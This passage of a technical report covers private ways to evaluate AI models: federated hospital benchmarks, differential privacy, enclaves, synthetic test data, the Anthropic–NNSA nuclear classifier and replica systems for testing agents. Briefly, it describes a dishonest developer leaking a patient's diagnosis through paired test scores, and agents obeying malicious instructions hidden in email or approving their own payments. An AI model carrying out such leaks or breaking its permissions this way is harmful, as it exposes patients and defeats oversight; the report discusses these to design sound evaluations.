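A follow-up study of patients after treatment has recruited more widely. According to MLCommons, 51 institutions had registered data for it on MedPerf by August 2024.

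### Combining scores from unequal sites

Suppose three hospitals test a diagnostic model on 900, 60 and 40 cases, and the model gets 92%, 75% and 60% right. (The numbers are invented.) Pooling the cases gives

$$\frac{828 + 45 + 24}{1{,}000} = 89.7\%,$$

while the plain average of the three scores is 75.7%.

Both figures are correct. The pooled score is the share of tested patients the model got right, and 90% of its weight comes from a single hospital. The plain average counts each hospital equally, so it is closer to what a similar hospital might expect. The developer will prefer the pooled score because it is higher, but a doctor at the smallest hospital needs to know that the model scored 60% there, which neither figure shows.

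The evaluator should therefore publish each site's score with its margin of error. A score of 60% on 40 cases has a margin of about 15 points either way at 95% confidence, so it is still far below 92%. The committee should also choose between pooling and averaging before anyone runs the model, because a choice made afterwards could decide whether the model passes.

### What a low score might mean

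A score of 60% may reflect a difference in how the hospital prepared its scans rather than how well the model diagnoses its patients. In the tumour challenge, the software aligned every scan to the same reference brain, resampled it to one-millimetre resolution and removed the skull from the image. If a site gets one of these steps wrong, the model receives images unlike any in its training.

A preparation error usually lowers every model's score on most of a site's scans. Unusually difficult patients can produce a similar pattern, so the evaluator needs another check. If a reference model scores normally on the sample cases but badly on the local ones, the software works and the problem is in the local data or its preparation. This check takes the evaluator time to set up, and each hospital needs someone who can investigate.

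Careful preparation also means that the test measures the model together with the preparation container. If the hospital later feeds the model scans straight from its own system, the model could perform worse than it did in the test.

The labels may be wrong too. After the tumour challenge, one of the organisers reviewed the labels for 1,201 patients at the 16 institutions that could share them, and found major errors in 125 (10.4%). Some outlines were empty or badly drawn, and in 43 cases the annotator had marked blood as growing tumour. With the same error rate on a yes-or-no test, a perfect model would score 89.6%, slightly too low to support a claim of 90% accuracy.

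Removing the bad cases didn't significantly change the challenge's results. Zenk and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained some of the same mistakes, which the models could have learned to repeat. The annotators were also free to start from an automatic outline and correct it, which might make their labels agree with the models more than an independent doctor's would.

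A second doctor can check the labels, but that is expensive. To reduce the cost, the organisers sorted the cases by how well a leading model's outline matched the label. The worst-matching fifth contained 54.4% of the errors, so a doctor who reviewed those roughly 240 cases would find about 68 of the 125. I would use this only together with a random sample, because checking only the cases where the model and the label disagree corrects the errors that lower the model's score but misses those that raise it.

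### Missing sites and hidden errors

Hospitals choose whether to take part, and those with spare computers and research staff are more likely to join. Karargyris and colleagues expect many benchmarks to begin with data holders who already have agreements. A model could do well at all of these sites and still fail at small clinics that were never asked. The evaluator can draw hospitals at random from a national list and pay for their staff and equipment, although some will still refuse.

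A subtler problem is that each hospital sees its score before deciding whether to upload it. In the example, if the smallest hospital withheld its result, the pooled score would rise from 89.7% to 90.9%, and a model that had narrowly missed a 90% target would pass. MedPerf can also let developers decide whether to share their models' results more widely, which allows the selective reporting seen on public leaderboards.

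A fairly easy remedy is for hospitals and developers to commit to publication before the run, and for the evaluator to list every site that registered but did not report. Hospitals may resist this, since a low score might reflect poor labelling by their own staff. The evaluator could publish scores without naming the hospitals, but with only three sites of very different sizes, anyone who knows the sizes can tell which score belongs to which hospital.

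Even a complete set of scores doesn't show why a model failed. In the tumour challenge, the organisers could look at failed cases only where they had the images. In those cases, models mistook signs of other diseases for swelling around the tumour and missed small growths separate from the main one. For the other sites, the organisers often lacked even basic information about scanners and patients. Zenk and colleagues consider such information, or the individual images and predictions, necessary for understanding failures.

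A local doctor could instead review the worst cases and sort them into categories fixed in advance, such as "missed small tumour", "poor scan" and "wrong label". The hospital would release only the totals. This takes specialists' time, and it can't reveal a kind of failure nobody listed. Totals of one or two can also point to a particular patient.

### How scores leak, and what noise costs

Each score reveals little, but someone who can order repeated tests can choose them to extract a secret. Suppose a dishonest developer has a copy of one patient's scan from a hospital's test set and wants to know the diagnosis. The developer submits two versions of a cancer-detection model that differ only in their output for that scan, which is "no cancer" in the first and "cancer" in the second. If the second version gets one more case right than the first, the patient has cancer. If it gets one fewer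 right, the patient doesn't.

Many data holders refuse to release figures about very small groups, but that wouldn't help here because both scores cover every patient. Reviewing the submitted model might not help either, since the special case can be hidden among a trained network's weights.

Adding random noise to each released count does help. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what is released, sets the amount of noise through a number called epsilon ($\varepsilon$). A smaller epsilon gives more privacy. For a count that one patient can change by at most one, a common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a standard deviation of

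$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}.$$

At an epsilon of 1, this is about 1.4 cases. If both diagnoses were equally likely beforehand, the dishonest developer comparing two noisy counts would guess the diagnosis correctly about 72% of the time, rather than every time as with exact counts.

Dividing the noise by the number of cases shows what it does to each hospital's score:

| Cases | Score | Standard error from chance | Noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Noise at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
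|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 92% | 0.9 points | 0.16 points | 1.6 points |
| 60 | 75% | 5.6 points | 2.4 points | 24 points |
| 40 | 60% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points | 35 points |

The noise affects the smallest hospital's score most, and in this example that is the hospital where the model fails. At an epsilon of 1, the failure is still easy to see because the noise raises the score's total standard error only from 7.7 to 8.5 points, while the gap to the largest hospital is 32 points. At an epsilon of 0.1, the noise hides the failure but hardly changes the largest hospital's favorable score of 92%.

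Noise is therefore most harmful when an evaluator wants to find the sites where a model does badly. Releasing only the pooled score would protect patients well with little loss of accuracy (at an epsilon of 1, noise on each of the three counts adds up to only 0.24 points), but it would hide the differences between sites. The better solution is to collect more cases at the small sites. With 160 cases instead of 40, the noise at an epsilon of 1 falls from 3.5 points to 0.9. A hospital may not have that many patients with a rare disease, and would then have to choose between a weaker privacy guarantee and a less precise score.

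Organisations already use epsilons in this range, though not necessarily to test models. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes a hospital pilot that applied an epsilon of 2 to all its aggregate reports and found the accuracy acceptable for management dashboards. Google used an epsilon of 1 per user for a published chart of how people use its Recorder app, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025). A phone app can draw on far more people than a hospital ward, so the same noise distorts its statistics much less.

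Repeated tests make the choice harder. If the dishonest developer could request the same two runs 100 times, with fresh noise each time, the noise would average out and reveal the diagnosis. The hospital therefore has to set a total epsilon and divide it among all the scores it releases. With a total of 1 split equally among 41 models, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of 58 cases, more than the smallest hospital has. More sophisticated accounting can reduce the noise, but each score still uses up some of the total epsilon.

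It therefore makes sense to send hospitals only a few models. Zenk and colleagues propose multi-site testing as a second phase, after a contest on a smaller central dataset. They have other reasons for this, but it would also use less of the epsilon budget. But the central contest might eliminate a model that would have done better at unusual sites.

### Protecting the model from the hospital

The measures described so far protect patients, but the developer still gives the weights to every hospital in the test. In 2023, Karargyris and colleagues left model owners to protect their own models and planned to add features for this later. They note that exposing a model risks more than trade secrets, because someone who has the model can sometimes reconstruct parts of its training data, which may include data from other hospitals' patients.

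One alternative they discuss is to put only a link to the developer's API in the container. The weights stay with the developer, but patients' records must be sent there under a contract that complies with health privacy law. This gives up the main advantage of federated evaluation, which is that the data doesn't have to move.

An enclave at the hospital protects both the model's weights and the patient data. The hospital starts the enclave on its own machine, and the developer checks the enclave's attestation before sending the key that decrypts the weights. The enclave has to keep the weights secret from the hospital that owns the computer, whereas in the Gemini pilot it had to keep secrets from a cloud company. The hospital needs suitable hardware and someone to maintain it, which is a lot to ask of a site contributing 40 cases.

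Massive Bio (2026), whose commercial service matches cancer patients to drug trials, says that its software runs in an enclave on BeeKeeperAI's platform and that patient data stays in the healthcare provider's environment. The service screens patients, but an evaluator could use the same arrangement to test a model.

MLCommons and Google put the enclave in the cloud instead. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a version of MedPerf that runs on Google's machines with H100 GPUs, the same type the Gemini pilot used. Researchers in the tumour project are already using it on private brain scans.

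In one example from this work, a model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. Mitchell doesn't say how many patients each had. Even if the second had only 40, its margin of error would be about 15 points either way, too small to explain the 32-point difference.

The cloud version spares each hospital from buying and maintaining special hardware, and could avoid the incompatible GPUs that left gaps in the 2022 results. But encrypted scans now have to leave the hospital, so its lawyers must again decide whether this counts as a transfer. The hospital also has to trust Google for both the machines and the attestation. Trask and colleagues, who used the same product, Confidential Space, report that Google's own services sign and verify the attestation.

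### When the records have to meet

Federated evaluation needs each site to hold everything required to score its own cases, so it fails when the evidence is split between organisations. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that advises people whether to go to hospital, and an evaluator wants to know how often someone it tells to stay at home is admitted within two days. The company knows what the chatbot said and the hospital knows who was admitted, so neither can compute the answer alone.

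A clean room can count the chatbot's mistakes by linking the two organisations' records. Both send their data to a protected server, where an agreed program matches the patients, counts the mistakes and releases one number. The server can be an enclave, and Google Cloud offers Confidential Space for such joint analysis. If the program misses a third of the patients because the organisations spell names differently, it will undercount the mistakes, so the clean room should also release the share of records it matched.

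In a simpler kind of clean room, only one organisation has data, and an outsider submits questions about it. Dailymotion let researchers study its recommendations this way in 2023. The setup took much less legal work than usual, but Beers and Toner point out that in such projects the company could refuse any question. They argue for laws that would require companies to accept important research, and cite a US bill covering social media companies and researchers vetted by the National Science Foundation.

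EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to apply the same method to a language model's training data. An evaluator wanted to know whether the data included material on three biological agents, chosen as fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. The dataset had more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web pages, with some non-public material from the UK's AI Safety Institute about the agents.

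The evaluator wrote a search program using mock data in the same format as the real documents and submitted it for review. EleutherAI approved the program, ran it on the real documents and inspected the results before releasing a summary. The program scored each document by how often it used the search terms, giving more weight to terms that were rare in the collection.

| Search term | Share of documents returned | Precision | Recall |
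|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returns. The bacterium was easiest to find, probably because writers refer to it in fewer ways. For RSV, only about one in nine returned documents was relevant, and the search missed 40% of the relevant documents.

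A search with a recall of 0.57 can still be good at detecting whether a collection contains any such material. If its misses were independent, it would miss all of five relevant documents only about 1.5% of the time. But many of the documents it missed in the trial described products and reagents, so the misses were probably not independent. The search might find nothing in a collection that contained only documents of that kind.

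The team could calculate recall because it knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator in a real audit won't know this, and EleutherAI concludes that evaluators must measure how well a search works before they submit it. An evaluator could also ask the developer to add some known documents and count how many the search finds, although a developer who knew which documents were added could make sure the search found them.

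The trial didn't protect against a dishonest data holder. EleutherAI ran the program on its own server and reviewed the output, so the evaluator had to trust that EleutherAI used the whole training set and left nothing out of the summary. EleutherAI lists verifying this as future work. An enclave could prove which program ran and on which files, but not that those files were the ones used to train the model.

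In March 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed an agreement with OpenMined to study such methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says they will use PySyft to run evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. They want these tests to meet the security requirements of developers and data owners and still be rigorous enough for researchers. The findings are meant to inform voluntary standards.

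One intended use is measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity. Employers have the necessary records, but few would hand them over, and they log completed tasks differently. Before comparing companies, researchers would have to agree on what counts as a completed task, much as the tumour researchers had to agree on what counts as a tumour.

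## Replacing private records with synthetic test data

A data holder that can't share its records and won't allow outside models on its systems can give the evaluator synthetic records instead. The evaluator can then run the test anywhere and as often as it likes, but the score is useful only if the model would handle real records in much the same way.

### How to make synthetic records

The oldest method is to fit a statistical model to the real records and sample from it. For example, a hospital counts how often each age, diagnosis and length of stay occurs, and how often each pair of values occurs together, then draws new records that match the counts. The artificial patients have plausible ages for their diagnoses, but patterns that involve three columns can be lost. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) used a more sophisticated generator of this type to prepare behavioural-health data for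 public release.

A second method is to train a generator, a neural network that learns from the real records and produces new ones. For text, the data holder can fine-tune a language model on its private documents and then prompt it to write similar ones. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) did this with film reviews and news articles, prompting the fine-tuned model for texts with a given label, such as a positive review. This method can capture detail that a table of counts misses, but the private text directly shapes the generator's weights.

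In the third method, a language model writes new items from a description, without seeing any private record. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three language models summary statistics on 12 variables for hip-fracture patients, and each model wrote 1,000 artificial patients. If the summary left out a relationship between variables, the models had to guess it. Momosaki and colleagues warn that statistical similarity doesn't establish that such data is clinically valid or private.

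Engineers can also write simulators for machines and physical processes. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) cautions that simulated data is often too clean and lacks the rare events found in real data. The paper is about training, but the same defect would make a test too easy.

### What differential privacy promises

Hospitals can add noise to the scores they release, and a data holder can protect a synthetic dataset in a similar way. The formal definition covers both. Let $M$ be the procedure that turns a private dataset into a release, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except for one person's record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible releases,

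$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Changing one record can therefore raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus $\delta$. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and 55 when it is 4.

Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit set by epsilon. It needs to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a hospital with 10,000 patients could pick one at random, publish that patient's whole file, and still meet the definition with an epsilon of zero and a delta of 1/10,000.

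*Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also describes the definition as a limit on how well any test can tell the two datasets apart. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain patient's record was in the private dataset, and accepts wrongly flagging about 5% of the people who weren't in it. At an epsilon of 1, the attacker can correctly identify at most 2.7 × 5%, or about 14%, of those who were. At an epsilon of 4, the limit rises to 98%, so the formal guarantee provides very little protection.

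To build this protection into a generator, engineers usually limit each record's effect on training and add noise at every step. After training the generator, they can draw any number of records from it without further privacy loss, whereas releasing more noisy scores adds to the loss.

### Why "synthetic" doesn't mean private

Without such protection, a synthetic record can be a near copy of a real one. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that a generator may need to memorise some records, especially unusual ones, if the data holder requires very useful output.

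Researchers measure the danger with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the private dataset. They often report the result as an AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random record from the dataset higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Meeus and colleagues reached 0.71 on the film reviews and 0.66 on the news articles, using only the synthetic text.

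*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) focuses on unusual records in four collections of medical, financial and legal text. Against a generator fine-tuned without differential privacy, the best attack identified 34–61% of members (records used in fine-tuning) in three of the collections, while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of non-members. Generators that weren't fine-tuned on the private text leaked much less.

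Differential privacy reduced the average AUC for the fine-tuned generator from 0.80 to 0.59. Sun and colleagues found that a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining leakage, and that the makeup of that tenth changed from one release to the next.

Some of this remaining leakage may be due to chance. Each setting had only about 50 members and 50 non-members, and the team reported the best of 32 attack scores after seeing the results. Even if none of the attacks worked, the best score could come close to 0.6. Chance can't explain the 0.80 score without differential privacy, though, so a data holder that fine-tunes a generator should treat differential privacy as necessary.

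Privacy protection can also ruin the synthetic data. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026), the standard private training method sometimes resisted attacks best, but in those cases models trained on its output reached only about 5% accuracy. An easier way for the data holder to reduce the risk is to release the synthetic text but not the generator. Meeus and colleagues estimate that a planted record must appear eight times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the text as from the generator.

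### Whether the substitute ranks models correctly

The best way to check a synthetic test set is to score the same models on it and on the real records. The data holder can run a few reference models on its own machines, as in a federated evaluation, and publish the comparison. Outsiders who use the synthetic set will then have some idea of its faults.

An evaluator who only wants to know which model is best needs the models to rank in the same order on synthetic data as on real data. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) shows that whether they do can depend on what differs between the systems. The study tested software that looks up documents before answering a question, using four collections, two of them from a company's private data. It used human questions as the standard and GPT-4o to write the synthetic ones.

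When the systems differed only in how they looked up documents, the two sets of questions mostly produced the same ranking. When the systems used different language models, the rankings often differed and were sometimes reversed. The synthetic questions were more specific than those real users asked, and van Elburg and colleagues suspect that questions written by GPT-4o gave that model an advantage. Each experiment had only four or five systems, and four systems can be ranked in just 24 ways, so chance could account for some of the agreement.

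In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each AI agent 16 hours to build a small, cheap substitute for one of two expensive benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) or Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks). The agent could see how seven models had performed on the original, and the team held back three more models for the final check. The purpose was to save money rather than protect secrets, but as with synthetic records, the team had to check whether the substitutes could stand in for the original.

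The ten substitutes ordered between 41% and 69% of model pairs correctly, where chance would be 50%. One of them ordered 70% of pairs correctly among the seven models its builder had seen, but only 14% of the pairs that included a new model. The data holder should therefore keep some reference models out of the building process and use them only for the final check. Stronger models released since then may build better substitutes.

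Some synthetic tests work well. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 face-recognition models on 12 synthetic and seven real sets of faces. It compared how the sets ranked the models, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The best two synthetic sets averaged 0.87 against the real sets, close to how well the real sets agreed with one another. The worst averaged −0.52, so a buyer who relied on it would tend to choose the poorer models.

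The two sets designed specifically for testing were the worst of the 12. Picking the set whose images were statistically closest to real ones didn't help much either, because several sets that scored better on that measure made worse tests than one of the best two. A data holder therefore still needs to run the comparison on real records, even if the synthetic ones look convincing.

### How far the scores shift

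Many claims depend on a model's score being accurate, not just on models being ranked correctly. For example, a hospital may require a model to find 90% of cancers.

Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, tested how well seven models extract facts from breast-cancer pathology reports. They used 864 synthetic cases and 90 real reports, in which experts had marked 6,651 facts. The paper reports drops of 11.3 to 32.0 percentage points from synthetic to real reports, but it compares overall accuracy on the synthetic cases with the share of facts found in the real ones. The table uses the share of facts found for both.

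| Model | Found in synthetic cases | Found in real reports | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 87.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 96.4% | 83.7% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 95.1% | 77.6% | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.7% | 77.3% | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93.3% | 70.4% | 22.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.0% | 67.3% | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 |

The seven models rank in the same order on the synthetic cases and the real reports, which would happen by chance only once in 5,040 times. But a hospital that required a score of 90% would have accepted all seven based on the synthetic cases and none based on the real reports. The models' scores also differed less on the synthetic cases, spanning less than eight points compared with 26 on the real reports.

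Hart and Bergamaschi designed the synthetic cases to include ambiguous wording and other difficulties, but they were still far too easy. The examples in the paper are short fragments, whereas real reports contain abbreviations, mistakes and facts that depend on something written elsewhere. No single correction would work for every model's score, because the weakest model lost nearly three times as many points as the strongest. The evaluator needs some real cases to correct the scores, using a method covered in the later discussion of deployed systems.

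Other studies also found that systems performed better on synthetic data. In *AgentSearchBench* (2026), which tests ways of searching for a suitable AI agent, synthetic queries ranked the methods in broadly the same order as realistic ones but gave notably higher scores. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), models agreed with the correct grades more closely on synthetic material than on human-made material, though the difference was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

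A substitute test can have a small average error and still rank models poorly. One substitute in *EvalBuilder* came within three points of the true scores on average but put only 43% of model pairs in the right order, because the models' true scores were close together. An evaluator should report ranking accuracy, average error and the spread of scores separately.

### Subgroups and rare records

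Synthetic data first attracted some evaluators because they had too few real records for small groups. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues trained a generator on a real test set of tabular data and used it to make extra records for groups such as young women or older Black people. For groups defined by two characteristics, this cut the average error in estimated performance from 20.29 to 11.90. The generator could help because it used patterns from the whole dataset to fill in the small groups.

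That result doesn't carry over directly to private testing. The 2023 generator learned from real test records without privacy protection, and van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail for groups with very few records. Adding privacy protection makes those groups even harder to model. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that membership attacks succeed more often against outliers and minorities, so their influence on the generator most needs limiting.

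Synthetic data can also lose fine detail while keeping broad patterns. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) used language models to rewrite real clinical notes, then trained other models on the rewritten notes. These models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital about as well as models trained on the original notes, and the study found no significant change in fairness. But performance fell by 4–10% at assigning billing codes from a list of about 8,000. Rewriting the notes in smaller chunks recovered much of the loss.

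The face-recognition results show a similar weakness at the extremes. The best two synthetic sets differed from the real ones by about 0.03 on average in overall accuracy. The average difference was 0.24 in the rate at which a system misses genuine matches when it is set strictly enough to make no false ones. The second measure depends on the few pairs of strangers who look most alike, and the synthetic sets had an unnatural share of such pairs.

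Suppose, then, that one patient record in 2,000 is of a type on which a model always fails, and that the model handles every other record correctly. Its true failure rate is 0.05%. The generator never produces the rare type, and the evaluator runs 10,000 synthetic tests without a failure. If the failure rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of

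$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%.$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the true rate is two-thirds higher than the bound because the bound applies to the generator's records, not to the hospital's patients. Running 100,000 synthetic tests would lower the bound to 0.003%, even further below the true rate. A random sample of 10,000 real records would contain about five of the rare type, with a less than 1% chance of containing none.

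Differential privacy can make this omission almost certain. If only one of the hospital's records is of the rare type, and the generator would never produce that type without it, the first term on the right of the inequality is zero, so the chance that the release contains the type is at most $\delta$. The generator can include the type more often only by drawing on other knowledge, such as medical textbooks in a language model's training data.

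Meeus and colleagues saw something similar without differential privacy. They planted very unusual text in the private data, and it left less trace in the synthetic output than ordinary text did, even though the generator had memorised it. That protects whoever wrote the text, but the evaluator has no test case like it.

The data holder can measure what is missing. Let $m$ be the share of real records whose type the generator never produces. In the worst case, the model fails on all of them, so

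$$p \le 0.03\% + m.$$

If the hospital draws 3,000 real records at random and finds a synthetic counterpart for each, it can put $m$ below 0.1%, and the combined bound becomes 0.13%. The combined bound assumes that the generator produces the other types in realistic proportions, and it holds with at least 90% confidence because it combines two 95% bounds. In this example, the check would have a 78% chance of exposing the missing type. Lowering the bound on $m$ to 0.03% would require checking 10,000 real records, as many as a real test would have used, and running more synthetic tests would not reduce that number.

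When someone knows what the rare types are, it is better to test each one separately. Doctors list the types and write or check 50 cases of each, and the hospital supplies the real frequencies. If a model fails all 50 cases of a type found in one patient in 2,000, its overall failure rate is at least 0.05%, and the evaluator knows which type it fails on. The doctors' involvement matters because, according to *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), generators are most likely to stereotype rare conditions or leave out their details, because they have had the fewest examples of them to learn from.

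### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, used synthetic data because each had information it couldn't share with the other. They wanted a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to identify conversations in which someone might be seeking help with a nuclear weapon. Much of the NNSA's knowledge of what to look for was classified, and Anthropic had to protect the privacy of users' conversations with its model, Claude.

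NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier.

To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the classifier on them, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the test. This process did not require the NNSA to see user conversations or Anthropic to see classified material.

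The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. All the errors were therefore missed concerning prompts. Since these misses were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of the whole set, about 73% of the 300 prompts were concerning and only about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%, even on similar prompts. Anthropic called the results preliminary and didn't say in its account whether the final scores came from prompts that weren't used in the refinement.

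Live traffic also has a very different mix of concerning and harmless conversations. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are concerning and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. (Both figures are invented.) The classifier would catch about 95 of the concerning ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine out of ten flags would be wrong. A test set of mostly concerning prompts can't show how high that share would be.

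Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August 2025 that Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited amount of Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture with synthetic data.

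The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending Claude deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic score that it works in the live service, though the testers were imitating people with bad intentions. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate would be fairly easy to estimate by reviewing flagged conversations. Estimating how many concerning conversations the classifier misses would require someone to read a large sample of those it let through, and protecting those conversations was one reason for using synthetic prompts.

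## Testing agents in a replica of the live system

Synthetic records are enough to test a classifier, but an AI agent also acts on what it reads and has to deal with the result. To find out whether the agent that handles a company's invoices and email stays within its permissions, the evaluator has to give it a mailbox to search, a payment system that accepts or rejects payments, and people who answer its messages. If the agent pays an invoice, it should see a lower account balance the next time it looks.

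Testing in a replica avoids the losses that provoking the live agent could cause, and it keeps the evaluator from seeing the private customer data that the live agent handles. But the result is useful only if the replica responds much as the live system would.

### From canned replies to a live twin

The simplest replica is a list of canned replies. When the agent asks for invoice 417, the test software returns a text that someone wrote in advance. The list needs no private data, and every agent gets the same text, which makes agents easy to compare. But the replies don't change when the agent acts, so if it pays invoice 417 and looks it up again, the invoice still appears as unpaid. The list also has no reply to requests its author didn't foresee, which a misbehaving agent is likely to make. Canned replies therefore suit tests of a single decision, such as whether the agent obeys a malicious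 instruction hidden in an email.

A working clone keeps track of what the agent has done. Engineers install a mail server and a copy of the invoice software, fill them with invented accounts, and run the agent there. Many companies already keep such a clone, called a staging version, to try out changes before customers see them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks in 2026 using AI models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its own research platform. The models found several real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

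A replica this close to the live system keeps the live records private, but it exposes how the company has set up its software. A flaw in the replica probably exists in the live system too, so someone has to keep the evaluator's report confidential.

To test agents that deal with customers, evaluators often use a language model to play the customer. To test hacking, they build networks of simulated computers, known as cyber ranges. AISI's hardest range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. It represents a fictional company, so there was no real company's data to protect.

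A digital twin costs the most to run, because somebody has to maintain the flow of data from the original as long as the twin is in use. That flow also brings back the privacy problem. A twin of a hospital's booking system would show real patients moving between wards. Removing their names might not protect them much, since the admission time and type of ward can be enough to identify someone.

The hospital could run the twin on its own machines and have the evaluator send in the agent, as in a federated evaluation, or it could run the twin in an enclave. It could also delay the data or blur the details, but this makes the twin less like the original. In every case the agent's transcript will quote the records it read, so the hospital has to control what leaves the test as well as what goes in. Data should flow only from the live system to the twin, so that nothing the agent does in the twin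 reaches a patient.

| Replica | What it hides | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canned replies | All live data | A few hours of writing | Lasting effects and unforeseen requests |
| Working clone | Live records, but not the software's set-up | Engineering, invented records and updates | Odd records and other companies' services |
| Simulated users | Real customers' conversations | Model fees and comparison with real people | The ways in which people are vague, impatient or wrong |
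| Simulated network | Any real organisation | Months of specialists' time | Staff, defenders and years of accumulated clutter |
| Digital twin | Little, unless the data holder adds protection | A permanent data link and repeated validation | Reactions that never occurred in the recorded data |

### What the copy has to get right

A replica can look convincing and still give the wrong result. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization*, propose judging a twin from the agent's side. Their agents share out capacity on mobile phone networks, but the definition works for other agents too. It has four parts:

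- **States**, $s$: what the agent can observe when it makes a decision. For the invoice agent, this is its instructions, the emails it has opened and the replies from its tools.
- **Actions**, $a$: what it can do next, such as send a message or approve a payment.
- **Transitions**, $P(s' \mid s, a)$: the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- **Rewards**, $R(s, a)$: what the agent gains or loses by the action, measured against its goal.

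The copy has its own transitions $\hat{P}$ and rewards $\hat{R}$. It has high fidelity if the agent sees the same kinds of state, has the same actions open to it, and finds that

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) \approx P(s' \mid s, a) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{R}(s, a) \approx R(s, a).$$

A replica used to test whether an agent breaks rules has to reproduce what the agent would gain by breaking them. If the invoice agent can finish a task faster by approving its own payment, that shortcut has to work in the replica whenever it would work in the live system.

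Small errors matter because an agent takes many steps. Suppose the copy's transitions are perfect but each reward is off by up to $\delta$, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the step before it. The total error can then reach

$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

or 100 times $\delta$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The measure that Tao and colleagues recommend also counts errors in the transitions. It puts an upper limit on how much performance an agent trained in the twin can lose when it moves to the real network. The guarantee is about performance on the agent's task, so it doesn't carry over to how often an agent breaks rules, unless the evaluator builds the rules into the reward.

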